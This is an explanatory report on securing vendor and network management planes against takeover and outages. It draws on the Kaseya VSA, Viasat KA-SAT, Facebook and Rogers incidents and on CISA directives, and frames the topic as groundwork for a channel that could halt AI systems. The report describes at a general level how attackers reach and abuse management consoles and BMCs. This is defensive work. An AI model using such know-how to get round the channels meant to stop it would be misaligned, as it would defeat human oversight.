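# Protecting vendor management planes from takeover, and what an AI stop channel would need

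## What a vendor management plane is and how it is taken over

A management plane is the set of consoles, interfaces, accounts and network paths that people use to configure, update, restart or disable computer systems. In a vendor management plane, a supplier or outside administrator holds these controls for many customers at once. This arrangement is common. The *JCDC RMM Cyber Defense Plan* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cites an estimate that about 90% of small and medium-sized businesses in the United States rely on an outside company for some of their computing. Customers save the cost of keeping their own technicians, but they share a risk, because an attacker who takes over the plane can issue commands that the managed systems accept as legitimate and can then disable all of those systems together. A channel built to halt AI systems on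 command would also be a management plane.

A dental practice might pay a local IT company to look after its twelve computers. The company installs a small program, called an agent, on each one. At two in the morning, a technician's console sends all twelve agents a command to install an update and restart. The console, the technician's account, the agents and the connections between them are part of the management plane. The data plane does the system's ordinary work, which here includes the appointment book, the X-ray archive and card payments. Both planes run through the same twelve computers, and on a small network they often share cables.

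In networking, the control plane is the part of a network that determines where traffic goes. *SDN* (Haleplidis, 2015), a terminology document for programmable networks, treats it separately from the management plane. Cloud companies often use "control plane" for both.

The IT company can run its console on its own server or rent a console from the firm that makes the management software. If it rents, the software firm runs one service for many customers and gives each a separate portion, called a tenant. *Cloud computing*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, defines a tenant slightly differently, as a group of users who share access to a set of resources, so one customer with several departments can have several tenants. Under either definition, an administrator of one tenant should be able to command only the machines in that tenant.

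This type of software is called remote monitoring and management, or RMM. CISA's definition includes the ability to change a machine's security settings, installed applications and local accounts with nobody sitting at it. CISA also depicts the industry as a chain in which RMM vendors supply managed service providers, and those providers serve small businesses, with all their employees and machines. Managed service providers are companies, like the dentist's IT firm, that run computing for other businesses.

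Many management planes also include an identity provider and baseboard management controllers (BMCs). An identity provider checks who a user or program is and issues proof that other systems accept. When a technician signs in to a console through an identity provider, the console relies on that proof, so an attacker who obtains valid proof looks like a technician. A BMC is a small processor in a server that allows remote control even when the main system is off. Hewlett-Packard sells its version as iLO and Dell as iDRAC. CISA's *BOD 23-02*, the guidance to a 2023 directive for US federal agencies, covers such controllers along with routers and firewalls, and warns that they should never be directly accessible from the public internet.

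### Three kinds of breach

"The vendor was hacked" can describe three quite different events, and different people could have applied protective measures in each.

In a breach of the vendor's own plane, the attacker gets into the systems from which the vendor runs its service or ships its updates, and can then potentially reach every tenant. Only the vendor can protect those systems, because only the vendor administers them. Customers can at most limit in advance what an outsider's access can do to them. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, a page of guidance for service providers and their customers, advises customers to do this by keeping a provider's accounts out of administrator groups, restricting those accounts to the systems the provider manages, disabling them when idle, and making all of the provider's traffic use one dedicated encrypted connection.

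In a breach of one customer's console on the vendor's service, the attacker signs in as an administrator of a single tenant, and the vendor's service works as designed. The 2026 attack on the medical-technology company Stryker was of this kind. The customer makes most of the protective choices, deciding who holds administrative rights, how they sign in and from which computers. The vendor decides which safeguards the service offers and which are on by default. The damage should stay within that tenant, but it can still be extensive if the customer is a service provider whose tenant contains all its clients' machines.

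The remaining case is a flaw in management software that customers run on their own servers. The vendor has to repair the faulty code, while the operator of each server decides whether strangers on the internet can reach it and how soon to install the repair. In *Kaseya Virtual System Administrator (VSA) Ransomware Attack* (2021), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises such operators to place the management tool behind a firewall or in a virtual private network, on a subnetwork used only for administration. The dental practice neither wrote the software nor runs the server, so it can't repair the flaw or restrict access to the tool.

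### The stages of a takeover

Most takeovers pass through four stages. The first is entry, in which the attacker gains a foothold, for example on an office computer whose user opened a deceptive email.

The attacker must next reach the plane by finding a route from the foothold to the console, server or interface that issues commands. The US National Security Agency's *Network Infrastructure Security Guidance* (2022) gives printers as an example of an easily exploited system from which attackers move on to others. It also warns of what it calls backdoor connections. If the router that links an organisation to its internet provider also has a direct link into the management network, an attacker who compromises that router bypasses all the firewalls.

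An attacker who can see a console's login page still needs an account or session with administrative rights, or a flaw that makes one unnecessary. The attacker can then issue commands, which the managed machines carry out because they come from the expected source with valid credentials.

Each of the five protective measures acts at a particular point in this sequence:

- A privileged access workstation (PAW), a locked-down computer that administrators use only for administration, acts at entry, since a machine without email or general web browsing is harder to trick its user into infecting.
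- Separation from the data plane acts at the stage of reaching the plane, by removing the routes that lead from systems doing ordinary work to the systems that command them.
- An out-of-band network also acts on reaching the plane, by carrying management traffic over a network that is separate, physically or virtually, from the one carrying ordinary traffic.
- Just-in-time rights act at the stage of gaining rights, by replacing standing privilege, which an account holds all the time, with rights that an administrator requests for a stated task and that soon expire.
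- Zero trust, a design that checks each request on identity, device and context and gives no access for network location alone, acts both when the attacker tries to gain rights and when each command goes out.

### Kaseya VSA, July 2021

Several stages can happen almost at once. Kaseya, a maker of IT management software, sold an RMM product called VSA (Virtual System Administrator) both as a cloud service and as software that customers ran on their own servers. On Friday 2 July 2021, just before the American Independence Day weekend, an affiliate of the criminal group REvil attacked the self-hosted version. Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* explains that the attackers used previously unknown flaws to bypass the login and run commands. They then used VSA's standard functions to send ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, to the managed machines.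 Kaseya found no evidence that VSA's code had been altered or that any cloud customer had been compromised. Entry, reaching the plane and gaining rights were roughly one step in this attack, because the attackers could contact the servers remotely and didn't need a valid login.

Three days later Kaseya (2021) announced that the attackers had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers. Its incident overview gives the number as "fewer than 60", all of them running VSA on their own servers. Kaseya counted customers, not machines, so the number of compromised management servers was probably similar, or somewhat higher if some customers ran more than one. About 35 of the 50 were managed service providers, according to the trade publication Channel Futures. Kaseya estimated that 800 to 1,500 of the 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses its customers manage were compromised.

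These figures imply 16 to 30 compromised businesses for each breached customer, or 23 to 43 for each of the 35 service providers if nearly all the businesses sat beneath them. Kaseya's customers as a whole average 23 to 29 managed businesses each, so the attackers seem to have hit customers of fairly ordinary size and reached many businesses because service providers usually manage many. They breached only about one Kaseya customer in 700.

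CISA confirms that the attack spread through a flaw in self-hosted VSA to service providers and then to their customers, but its guidance gives no victim count. The totals therefore depend on Kaseya's own reporting, and Kaseya had an interest in keeping them low. Sophos, a security company, had evidence of more than 70 affected service providers. That is more than Kaseya's total for customers of every type, so the two counts can't both be right about the providers. Sophos also had evidence of more than 350 other affected organisations, far fewer than Kaseya's figure for downstream businesses. Security experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) in the first days that it was too early for Kaseya to know the true impact. REvil claimed to have infected more than a million devices, which is hard to believe. It would require nearly 700 devices at each of 1,500 businesses, and Kaseya describes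 the typical one as a dentist's office or local restaurant with fewer than 30 employees. A reasonable estimate is dozens of servers and between several hundred and 1,500 businesses.

The number of businesses affected also understates the disruption, because a lot can stop inside a single business. Most of the 800 shops of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed over the weekend because their cash registers had stopped working. More than 100 kindergartens in New Zealand reportedly went offline, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported effects in at least 17 countries.

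Kaseya switched off its own cloud service as a precaution within about an hour of the first warning, but it could only ask the owners of self-hosted servers to do the same. Many did so quickly. The security firm Kroll relayed a count from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in which the number of VSA servers reachable from the internet fell from over 2,200 to under 140 by the Sunday. Kaseya credits its speed for the small share of customers hit, and it may be right, although the attackers may also have picked a limited set of targets. Kaseya's *Important Notice August 4th, 2021* (2021), a running log of the incident, explains that the company would patch the cloud service first "as we control every aspect of that environment".

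Patches for both versions came on 11 July, after several postponements. For those nine days, even customers the attackers had not touched could not use their management plane, and CISA advised businesses to return to installing updates manually.

Some accounts lost these distinctions. *Details of the REvil Ransomware Attack*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021), described the event as the infection of "a single managed service provider" through a flaw in that provider. Kaseya was the software's vendor, and the attackers had entered dozens of separate servers that its customers ran. Kaseya had to fix the code, but their operators had left some 2,200 servers reachable from the internet. A reader of Schneier's account would wrongly conclude that better internal security at one company could have prevented everything.

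The Kaseya attack shows how far a takeover can reach, but the attackers got in by a less typical route. Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, told the US Senate that the attack was more ambitious than what ransomware groups usually attempt. He said most of them exploit known weaknesses or a failure to follow accepted practice, rather than previously unknown flaws (Goldstein, 2021, *America Under Cyber Siege*).

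### Why malware defences catch so little

Antivirus programs look for files that resemble known malware and programs that behave suspiciously. A management agent's legitimate work looks suspicious too, because it installs software, runs scripts, changes security settings and restarts machines, often at night and on hundreds of computers at once. Whether an order is an attack depends on who gave it and why, and the machine receiving it usually has no information about either. Sophos observed that a machine attached to a VSA server will perform whatever task the server requests "without question".

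Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) reports that Kaseya required customers to exempt its agent's working folders from malware scanning, presumably so that scanners would not interfere with legitimate updates. The attackers' first files landed in an exempt folder. Their command also tried to turn off Windows' built-in protections, which an agent with system-level privileges can do. NSA warns more generally that malicious use of RMM software lets attackers get past antivirus defences. CISA groups this misuse with attacks that use tools already on the victim's network and so need no inherently malicious files.

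Some defences did work in July 2021. Sophos found that several products detected the ransomware, and that its own protection against mass encryption ignored folder exemptions and would have blocked the damage. Sophos sells that protection, but the claim is plausible because the ransomware was a foreign program doing something few legitimate programs do. An attacker who only wants to halt machines doesn't need a foreign program. Many management tools can already restart machines, erase disks or lock out users, and using these functions leaves no unfamiliar file for an antivirus scanner to detect.

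## Separating the management plane from the data plane

A managed machine usually can't tell a hostile order from a legitimate one, so the people who run it have to limit who can give orders at all. The most basic way to do this is to separate the management plane from the data plane. Separation holds when nobody with only data-plane access can do any of the following:

- Reach a management interface, by opening a connection to a console, login page or port that accepts administrative commands (the reachability test).
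- Reuse a management credential, such as a password, key or signed-in session that an administrator left behind on an ordinary machine (the credential test).
- Alter management software, which includes the console, the agents on managed machines and the updates for both (the software test).

Many people have data-plane access. At the dental practice, they include the receptionist, a patient on the waiting-room wifi, and an attacker who has infected either one's computer. A stranger on the internet has even less access, so a console that strangers can reach also fails the reachability test.

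A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose the practice's IT company moves its console to a network that the practice's computers can't contact. The console now passes the reachability test. But if a technician once signed in to the receptionist's computer with the password that also opens the console, and the computer kept a copy, an attacker on that computer has a management credential and needs only a way to reach the console. And if the console collects its updates from a shared folder that office staff can edit, the attacker doesn't need the password and can instead change an update that the console will later install.

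In the Kaseya attack, good passwords and untampered software didn't protect the operators of self-hosted servers, because attackers needed only one flaw in a server exposed to the internet.

### How administrators build the separation

Most network devices and servers offer a dedicated management interface, which may be a separate socket or just a separate address. Administrators can put all these interfaces on their own subnetwork (a range of addresses) or virtual local area network (VLAN). A VLAN divides one set of switches and cables into several networks that can exchange traffic only through a router or similar device. The NSA considers it stronger to divide the networks physically with firewalls or filtering routers, because an attacker then has to compromise the device in between. Some organisations go further and build a physically separate network for management.

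An address range blocks nothing by itself, so the routers and firewalls at its edge need default-deny rules, which list the few permitted connections and refuse everything else. For the IT company, the list might contain a single entry that lets one computer contact the console on one port. A new printer or a forgotten test server then can't reach the console unless somebody deliberately allows it. To keep backdoor connections from bypassing these rules, NSA advises checking that all of a device's connections lead to areas with similar security levels.

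The one permitted computer is often a jump host, a hardened machine at the entrance to the management network. A technician signs in to the jump host and opens the console or router from there. The console and routers refuse connections from any other address, so an infected office computer can't load their login pages. The operator can also record sessions in one place. But an attacker who takes over the jump host, or the laptop of someone signed in to it, can reach everything the technician can.

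To pass the credential test, technicians also need separate accounts for email and administration, and they should never type the administrative password into an ordinary computer. Both accounts may still be in the same directory, the database of an organisation's accounts and their rights. If so, whoever controls the office directory can reset an administrator's password or create a new administrator. A separate directory for management accounts, configured not to trust the office one, prevents this, but the organisation then has a second system to maintain.

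A vendor can pass the software test by signing its updates with a secret key, so that consoles and agents reject any program without a valid signature. The signing key and the machines that build the updates then need the same protection as the console.

Separate logging lets an operator notice these failures but doesn't prevent them. An attacker who takes over a console can delete the logs stored on it, so NSA recommends several dedicated log servers elsewhere on the network. It also recommends that filters log at least the traffic they block and all successful and failed administrator attempts to access critical devices.

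### What the US government requires of its own agencies

On 13 June 2023, CISA made part of this compulsory for US federal civilian agencies through Binding Operational Directive 23-02. CISA defines a networked management interface as a dedicated device interface that is accessible over network protocols and meant only for authorised users to administer a device, a group of devices or the network itself. The directive covers routers, switches, firewalls, proxies, load balancers, virtual private network (VPN) concentrators and BMCs. It applies when the interface uses protocols for remote management over the public internet.

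An agency has 14 days to act after CISA notifies it of an exposed interface or it finds one itself. It must either remove the interface from the internet, so that only the internal network can reach it, or put the interface behind a policy enforcement point, a separate checkpoint that allows or refuses each request. CISA prefers the second option. Agencies must also protect every new device in one of these ways. An agency that can't meet the deadline must send CISA a remediation plan within the same 14 days.

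CISA's implementation guidance illustrates one banned arrangement, in which anyone on the internet can contact the interface, and three acceptable ones:

- Any machine inside the enterprise network can reach the interface.
- Administrators can reach it only from a management network, through a jump host.
- Administrators divide the management network into small segments and reach each one through a policy enforcement point.

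The loosest of these arrangements satisfies the directive but fails the reachability test. If every machine in the enterprise can contact a router's login page, an office computer compromised through a malicious email can contact it too. CISA recommends an isolated management network but doesn't require one, and notes in its guidance that simply taking the interface off the internet may be a quicker first step. The directive mainly bans the worst arrangement, exposure to the internet, and does little about credentials or software.

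That arrangement was common enough to need a ban. In June 2023 the internet-scanning company Censys (2023) examined more than 50 federal organisations and sub-organisations and found nearly 250 exposed web interfaces for network appliances. It also found several exposed out-of-band console servers, which are meant to provide a protected way in. The share of machines affected is unclear. The web interfaces would amount to about 2% of the more than 13,000 hosts Censys lists. But SC Media quoted a version of the same post in which the researchers had examined the services on a subset of about 1,300 hosts, which would make the share nearly 19%. Censys later edited its description of the hosts "for clarity".

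The Censys count is a baseline and doesn't show that agencies missed the 14-day deadline, although The Record's *CISA working with agencies to pull exposed network tools from public internet* presents these interfaces as still exposed after it had passed. The 14 days start when somebody notifies the agency or the agency finds the interface, and CISA had given itself 30 days to begin sending notices.

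It is hard to establish whether the agencies later complied. The directive requires CISA to report on compliance to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the White House budget office within six months and then yearly, but no such report appears to be public. Goldstein (2023), in *Evaluating Federal Cybersecurity Governance*, told Congress that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of flaws that attackers were known to exploit. He gave no such figure for exposed management interfaces, saying only that CISA was identifying them and working with agencies to reduce them.

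James Cochran of the security company Tanium told The Record that the 14-day deadline was "not a responsible timeline" and compared the approach to sawing through tangled wires. A commentator in The CyberWire warned that removing the interfaces could make remote management harder for agencies and the service providers they hire. The concern is valid, because people often expose an interface so that a technician can use it from home. Censys thought many of the exposures were probably accidents caused by misconfiguration or forgotten older systems. Disconnecting those should cause little disruption once somebody has worked out who uses the device.

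CISA has since addressed the devices that do the filtering. Directive 26-02 (February 2026) tells agencies to phase out firewalls, routers and similar "edge" devices that no longer receive security updates. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* gives 5 May 2026 as the deadline for an inventory, with further deadlines over 24 months. Such a device can undermine both the reachability test and the credential test. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes CISA's warning that edge devices combine extensive reach into a network with "integrations with identity management systems". *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) describes Directive 26-04, which sets repair deadlines by risk and concerns separation only indirectly.

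### Viasat KA-SAT, February 2022

The attack on the KA-SAT satellite internet service on the day Russia invaded Ukraine shows how much can depend on a single entry point. KA-SAT provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat had bought the consumer business in April 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the former owner Eutelsat, still ran the ground network for Viasat. According to researchers who spoke to Andrea Valentino of the magazine Aerospace America, the attackers entered through a VPN appliance that Skylogic also controlled. Such appliances let staff connect from outside over an encrypted link.

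On the afternoon or early evening of 23 February, someone tried several times to log in to this VPN in Turin and failed. The attacker found a working credential hours later, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, which covers a 2023 talk by Viasat's security chief Mark Colaluca. Viasat's March 2022 statement attributes the entry to a misconfiguration in the appliance but doesn't describe the misconfiguration. Either way, the attacker reached what Viasat calls the "trusted management segment" of the network, and moved from there to the segment from which operators run the modems.

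The attacker then sent what Viasat describes as legitimate management commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and the modems could no longer join the network. The heaviest losses came within about 45 minutes on the morning of 24 February. By Colaluca's figures, 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems went down, or between a third and two fifths.

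Viasat maintains that a factory reset could restore the modems, but replacing them was often faster, so it had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to distributors by the end of March. The damage also spread to people who didn't know they depended on Viasat. It affected 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in Germany, and Valentino reports that operators could no longer command them remotely. The turbines' management plane evidently ran over Viasat's data plane.

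Viasat's network failed the reachability test. VPN gateways usually face the internet, and an attacker who got past this one could too easily reach the systems that command modems. Ruben Santamarta, a researcher in Spain who examined two of the modems, told Valentino that nobody should be able to compromise an entire network from one point of access. Viasat replied that it does divide its network into segments and partitions. Those between groups of customers kept the attack within one consumer partition and away from the aviation and government customers Viasat manages directly, but the barriers between the VPN and the modem controls did not stop the attacker.

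The credential test probably failed as well. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that Viasat still didn't know in 2023 how the attackers got into the VPN. Colaluca ruled out default passwords and previously unknown flaws, and said the company had considered an insider. The test failed if the attackers stole a login from an ordinary machine or a partner company, but if an insider with management rights helped them, separation from the data plane wouldn't have stopped them.

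Accounts differ most over whether the attackers used Viasat's software or its update process. Viasat said in 2022 that it had no evidence that they had used its normal process for updating modems or tampered with its software. According to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, the security company SentinelOne argued a day later that a supply-chain attack was most likely. Colaluca's 2023 account, as reported by The Record, falls somewhere between the two, because it describes the attackers reaching a server that delivered software updates and using it to send the destructive program.

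Reversemode's *VIASAT incident* (2022), Santamarta's own analysis, may reconcile these accounts. He found that the management server could install a program on the modem without a signature check or a full update, though he doesn't assert that the attackers used this function. If they did, they delivered new software through the management plane without using the ordinary update process. The software test, strictly applied, would then not have failed, because the attackers already had management access when they installed the program. A signature check might still have limited what they could do with that access.

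The attackers also flooded the network with requests, more than 100,000 in five minutes by Colaluca's count, so that modems that dropped off couldn't reconnect. Viasat traced this traffic to modems or customers' equipment in Ukraine, so the flood needed no management access. Gregory Falco, who co-wrote a Johns Hopkins University study of the attack, told Valentino in 2022 that there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for the flood. Viasat's later figures are evidence against his claim, though they come from the company itself.

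About ten hours passed between the failed logins and the first signs of trouble. If someone had been monitoring a separate log server, Skylogic might have had time to close the VPN, although a few failed logins are common. Colaluca thought "a little bit more hygiene" could probably have prevented the less sophisticated part of the attack.

Directive 23-02 would probably not have helped Viasat, even if it had existed at the time and applied to the company. It bans direct access from the internet to the administrative interfaces of listed devices, and Viasat's modem-management servers were already behind a VPN. The directive would have covered the VPN's own administrative interface, but not the login page for ordinary staff.

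### Cloud consoles on the public internet

Cloud services seem to make the reachability test pointless, because administrators can open a cloud console in a browser from anywhere, and attackers can load the same public login page. Vendors designed it this way because customers want to manage their machines without first building a private network to the vendor. CISA appears to accept this, since Directive 23-02 exempts the portals and programming interfaces that customers use to manage cloud services. The directive can still cover devices that an agency runs on rented cloud infrastructure.

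The usual reply is that isolation in the cloud has to come from identity and tenant boundaries. A stranger can reach the login page but should not be able to use any function behind it. The service checks who is making the request, then whether that person's tenant contains the target machine. Checking credentials therefore matters much more than it does on a private network, where an attacker with a stolen password still needs a route to the console. In the cloud, a stolen password or session may be all the attacker needs, unless the customer has set further conditions for access.

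This reply is right in principle, but it depends on customers switching the protections on. CISA tried to make federal agencies do so with Directive 25-01, issued in December 2024. According to CISA's *Securing Federal Networks*, agencies must identify their cloud tenants, install assessment tools and match their settings to CISA's secure baselines. The deadline was June 2025. Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that 88 of 102 agencies had not put all the mandatory policies in place. By February 2026, 78 still had not.

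The department's inspector general described this as no improvement, though by these figures ten more agencies had complied. An agency counts as non-compliant if it misses even one policy, so the totals overstate how many tenants were easy to enter. But the missing policies included some that the identity argument depends on, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and blocking outdated login methods. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. A private vendor has more power to enforce its rules because it can refuse logins that don't meet them.

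Customers can't do much about the tenant boundary, because the vendor writes and runs the code that enforces it. But they can limit the damage by dividing their machines among several tenants with different administrators, much as KA-SAT's partitions kept the attack from reaching some groups of users.

The objection also applies only to the consoles that vendors offer to customers. Customers don't use the tools that a vendor's own engineers use to run the service, so there is seldom a good reason to put those tools on the public internet, and a vendor can require them to pass all three tests.

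## Out-of-band management networks

A management plane can pass all three tests of separation and still be useless during an outage if its commands travel over the network it manages, which is called in-band management. A fault in the main network, which carries ordinary traffic, then also cuts off the administrators who would repair it. An out-of-band network gives management traffic its own path.

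The US Defense Information Systems Agency's *Network Management Security Guidance At-a-Glance* (2017) distinguishes out-of-band from in-band management. A true out-of-band interface doesn't forward any ordinary traffic, so congestion or failures in the main network don't stop an administrator from managing the device. Operators who manage in-band can mark management traffic for priority, which helps when links are congested but not when a router stops working.

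### Building the second path

If a mistaken setting cuts a data centre's main router off from the network, a technician at home can still reach the site through an independent uplink, such as a mobile modem or a line from a different internet provider. The technician signs in at a VPN gateway and then connects to a jump host inside the out-of-band network.

The technician can reach the router from there in two ways. One is through a dedicated management switch, which is connected to the management sockets of the site's routers and servers. The other is through a console server, a box with many serial ports, each wired to the console port of one device. A console port accepts typed commands even when the device's network settings are wrong, so it often works when the management socket doesn't.

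The technician also needs several services that are easy to forget. DISA counts login, log and time servers as parts of a management network. Clocks must be accurate because certificates and one-time login codes can fail if they drift. The network also needs its own DNS, the service that turns names into numerical addresses, unless the technician has a list of the addresses.

Cisco's *Out of band best practices* (2025) describes a demanding version of this network for telecoms companies and data centres. Each site has two management routers and two management switches, and each device has two power supplies on separate circuits. Each router has at least two links to other sites over physically different routes. Management traffic should never cross the devices it controls. To limit the cost, Cisco suggests reusing retired equipment from the main network if it still has a support contract,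 because management traffic needs few advanced features. Cisco also wants the network to be "air-gapped", but it recommends VPN access for remote staff, so the network isn't fully isolated.

### Physical and virtual segmentation

Operators can build the second path from separate equipment or by partitioning the equipment they already have. NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) compares the two approaches, mainly on security and cost.

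With physical segmentation, management traffic has its own switches, cables and servers. NSA considers this design the most secure, but also expensive to install and maintain. For critical devices such as the routers and firewalls at the network's edge, it recommends console servers, which connect to each device by serial cable, because they create what it calls a protocol break. The cable carries typed text, not network traffic, so an attacker who controls one router can't use the cable to open connections to the others.

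With virtual segmentation, management traffic shares cables and switches with ordinary traffic, and the operator keeps the two apart with VLANs, separate routing tables or encrypted tunnels. This is cheaper but less secure, because one wrong setting can send management traffic over the main network, where other devices might capture it. NSA therefore recommends strong encryption.

Many networks carry management traffic partly over dedicated equipment and partly over shared networks. DISA describes sites that have dedicated management switches but no dedicated line back to the operations centre, so the traffic travels there through an encrypted tunnel over a shared network. Encryption protects the traffic's contents, but the tunnel fails whenever the shared network does. Cisco discourages using VPN services to link management sites because of concerns about security and complexity.

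NSA also warns that if the management network shares login or logging servers with the main network, those servers create a "hop point" between the two. It says designers of virtually segmented networks often overlook this flaw. An attacker who compromises a shared login server can reuse credentials from it to enter the management network, no matter how well the operator has separated the cables and switches.

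Cisco gives nearly the opposite advice on logins. It recommends tying VPN access to a central directory such as Microsoft's Active Directory, with separate groups for different roles, so that administrators can apply one set of rules and audit it easily. A departing employee also loses all access at once. But if office staff use the same directory, it becomes the shared server that NSA warns about. A separate directory for management logins would avoid that problem and keep most of the convenience.

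### Keeping attackers out and keeping administrators in

People buy out-of-band networks to keep the management plane out of reach of attackers on the main network, and to let administrators reach their devices when the main network has failed. They often assume that one design will serve both purposes.

A management VLAN with strict filters and its own login server can be good at keeping attackers out, but its traffic passes through the same switches as all other traffic, so administrators lose access when those switches fail. A console server with a mobile modem gives administrators access during almost any outage, but if it has a factory-set password, anyone else who finds it can log in too.

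A shared login server undermines both benefits, because attackers can use it to cross into the management network and administrators can't sign in when it's down. A shared power circuit doesn't help attackers get in, but its failure can disable the recovery path. An operator therefore has to check for each benefit separately.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's data centres lost their connections to each other and to the internet. Facebook (2021) explained that during routine maintenance somebody had issued a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command instead took down every backbone connection. An audit tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

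Facebook had configured its DNS servers to withdraw from the internet whenever they couldn't contact the data centres, on the assumption that the server had a bad connection. When the backbone went down, they all withdrew at once. The servers still worked, but nobody could reach them, and many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages failed.

Facebook had out-of-band access, but it was also down, and the company didn't say why. A contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, asked whether the loss of DNS had broken it. That would fit with the failure of the internal tools, though the out-of-band network may also have used the backbone. It almost certainly shared some dependency with the main network.

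Recovery therefore depended on engineers travelling to the data centres. Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers needed extra time to get authorised access. Once they had restored the backbone, they brought services back gradually, because a sudden surge could have caused new crashes. Power use at some data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts.

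Facebook didn't state the length of the outage. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021) puts it at more than five hours, and ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, at more than seven. They probably differ on when to count the services as restored.

Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It credited these drills for the smooth restart, but it had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone and said it would look for ways to do so. It announced no specific change to its out-of-band network.

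The company defended the physical security that had slowed its engineers, arguing that better everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This is a reasonable defence of physical security, but it doesn't explain why the engineers needed physical access, since a working out-of-band network would have let them start work remotely. Still, each remote path gives attackers another target, so a company could sensibly accept some delay in return for having fewer of them.

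### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, ran its management network over the same core network that it managed. That core carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, during the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to the core, Rogers engineers deleted a filter on a router that feeds it. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, the core routers then received more routing information than they could process and began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many couldn't call 911.

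The engineer making the change also lost the connection at 4:43. Rogers (2022) told the regulator that the engineer couldn't update or close the ticket for the work. Other remote staff also lost the management network, and the operations centre had no backup link from another provider. Most staff used Rogers for their own phone and internet service, so they struggled to contact each other.

As at Facebook, staff had to travel to restore service. Rogers told the regulator in its first letter that teams had to go to central locations where they could establish access to the management network. The letter is attached to *Witness Statement of Ron McKenzie* (McKenzie, 2022), which Rogers' technology chief filed in a competition case. Staff reached the operations centre 2 hours and 7 minutes after the outage began. Some had SIM cards from rival carriers, under a 2015 arrangement with Bell and Telus,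 but Xona Partners found there were too few. Rogers took nearly five hours to send more to its remote sites.

The isolation caused problems beyond the repair. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 911 networks, which it blamed on its operations centre having no connection. At about six in the morning it had also warned Bell and Telus to watch for cyberattacks, so it evidently couldn't yet rule one out. It couldn't transfer its mobile customers to Bell and Telus, partly because it had lost access to its subscriber databases.

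Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause of the outage and about 26 in total to restore everything. Xona Partners attributes only part of the delay to the lack of access. Engineers couldn't read the failed routers' error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, so they suspected the wrong one. A good out-of-band network, with logs stored outside the core, could have shortened those 14 hours considerably. It would have helped less during the remaining 12, when engineers restored the network in stages to keep millions of phones from reconnecting at once and overloading it.

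A cheaper safeguard might also have helped. Operators can set a router to return to its previous configuration if the engineer loses contact with it before confirming a change. Rogers had not enabled this feature, but Xona Partners is unsure whether it would have worked in this case.

Rogers has since built a physically and logically separate management network. At some sites, out-of-band links from other providers connect to the console equipment, and the operations centre has backup connections. Rogers also gave rival carriers' SIM cards to everyone on its incident teams. CRTC's *General Information*, the regulator's public file on the outage, lists a July 2025 letter in which Rogers confirmed that it had carried out all of Xona Partners' recommendations. In July 2026 Rogers wrote that the measures remained effective. These are the company's own assurances, and much of the technical detail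 is confidential.

The best-known change was Rogers's decision to split its core in two, with one core for mobile traffic and one for fixed-line. Rogers put the cost at 261 million Canadian dollars in August 2022, and McKenzie put it at 286 million in October. With two cores, a similar mistake should disable only half of the services. But the split separates one part of the data plane from another, and wouldn't by itself have given the engineers access to the network.

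### Baseboard management controllers

The outages at Facebook and Rogers were accidents, so they show only whether administrators could get access. Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are a better test of whether operators keep attackers out.

A BMC has its own firmware and network address, as Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) explains. It keeps working while the server is shut down, as long as it has power. An administrator can use it to restart a server whose main system has crashed, or to switch off one that no longer responds to commands. This also makes BMCs relevant to stopping AI systems at the hardware level.

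The same independence also helps attackers. In announcing joint guidance with CISA, NSA (2023) warned that attackers could use a BMC to turn off a server's security features, alter data on attached storage, or spread disruptive instructions across a network. Security software on the server's main system may not detect this, because the BMC operates beneath it. Companies also use central tools to manage the BMCs of many servers at once, so an attacker who takes over such a tool gains control of all those BMCs.

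The two agencies advise operators to:

- replace weak BMC credentials and settings
- monitor the integrity of the firmware and keep it up to date
- put BMC connections on a virtual network of their own

According to CISA, operators often overlook all of these. The agencies ask only for virtual separation here, presumably because few organisations would rewire every server. That is a sensible minimum against attackers, but a BMC on a VLAN still becomes unreachable if the switch carrying the VLAN fails. Many servers also let the BMC share the main system's network socket, which saves a cable but makes the BMC depend on that socket too.

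Serious flaws have kept appearing since then. In 2025 the security company Eclypsium reported a flaw in AMI's BMC firmware that let attackers bypass the login. SecurityWeek noted that it resembled a 2023 flaw and could expose many devices because AMI's firmware is widely used. The flaw's entry in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, links to June 2025 reports that CISA had warned of attackers exploiting it. In April 2026 Cisco fixed ten flaws in its own server controller, the worst of which let an attacker gain full administrative access without a password.

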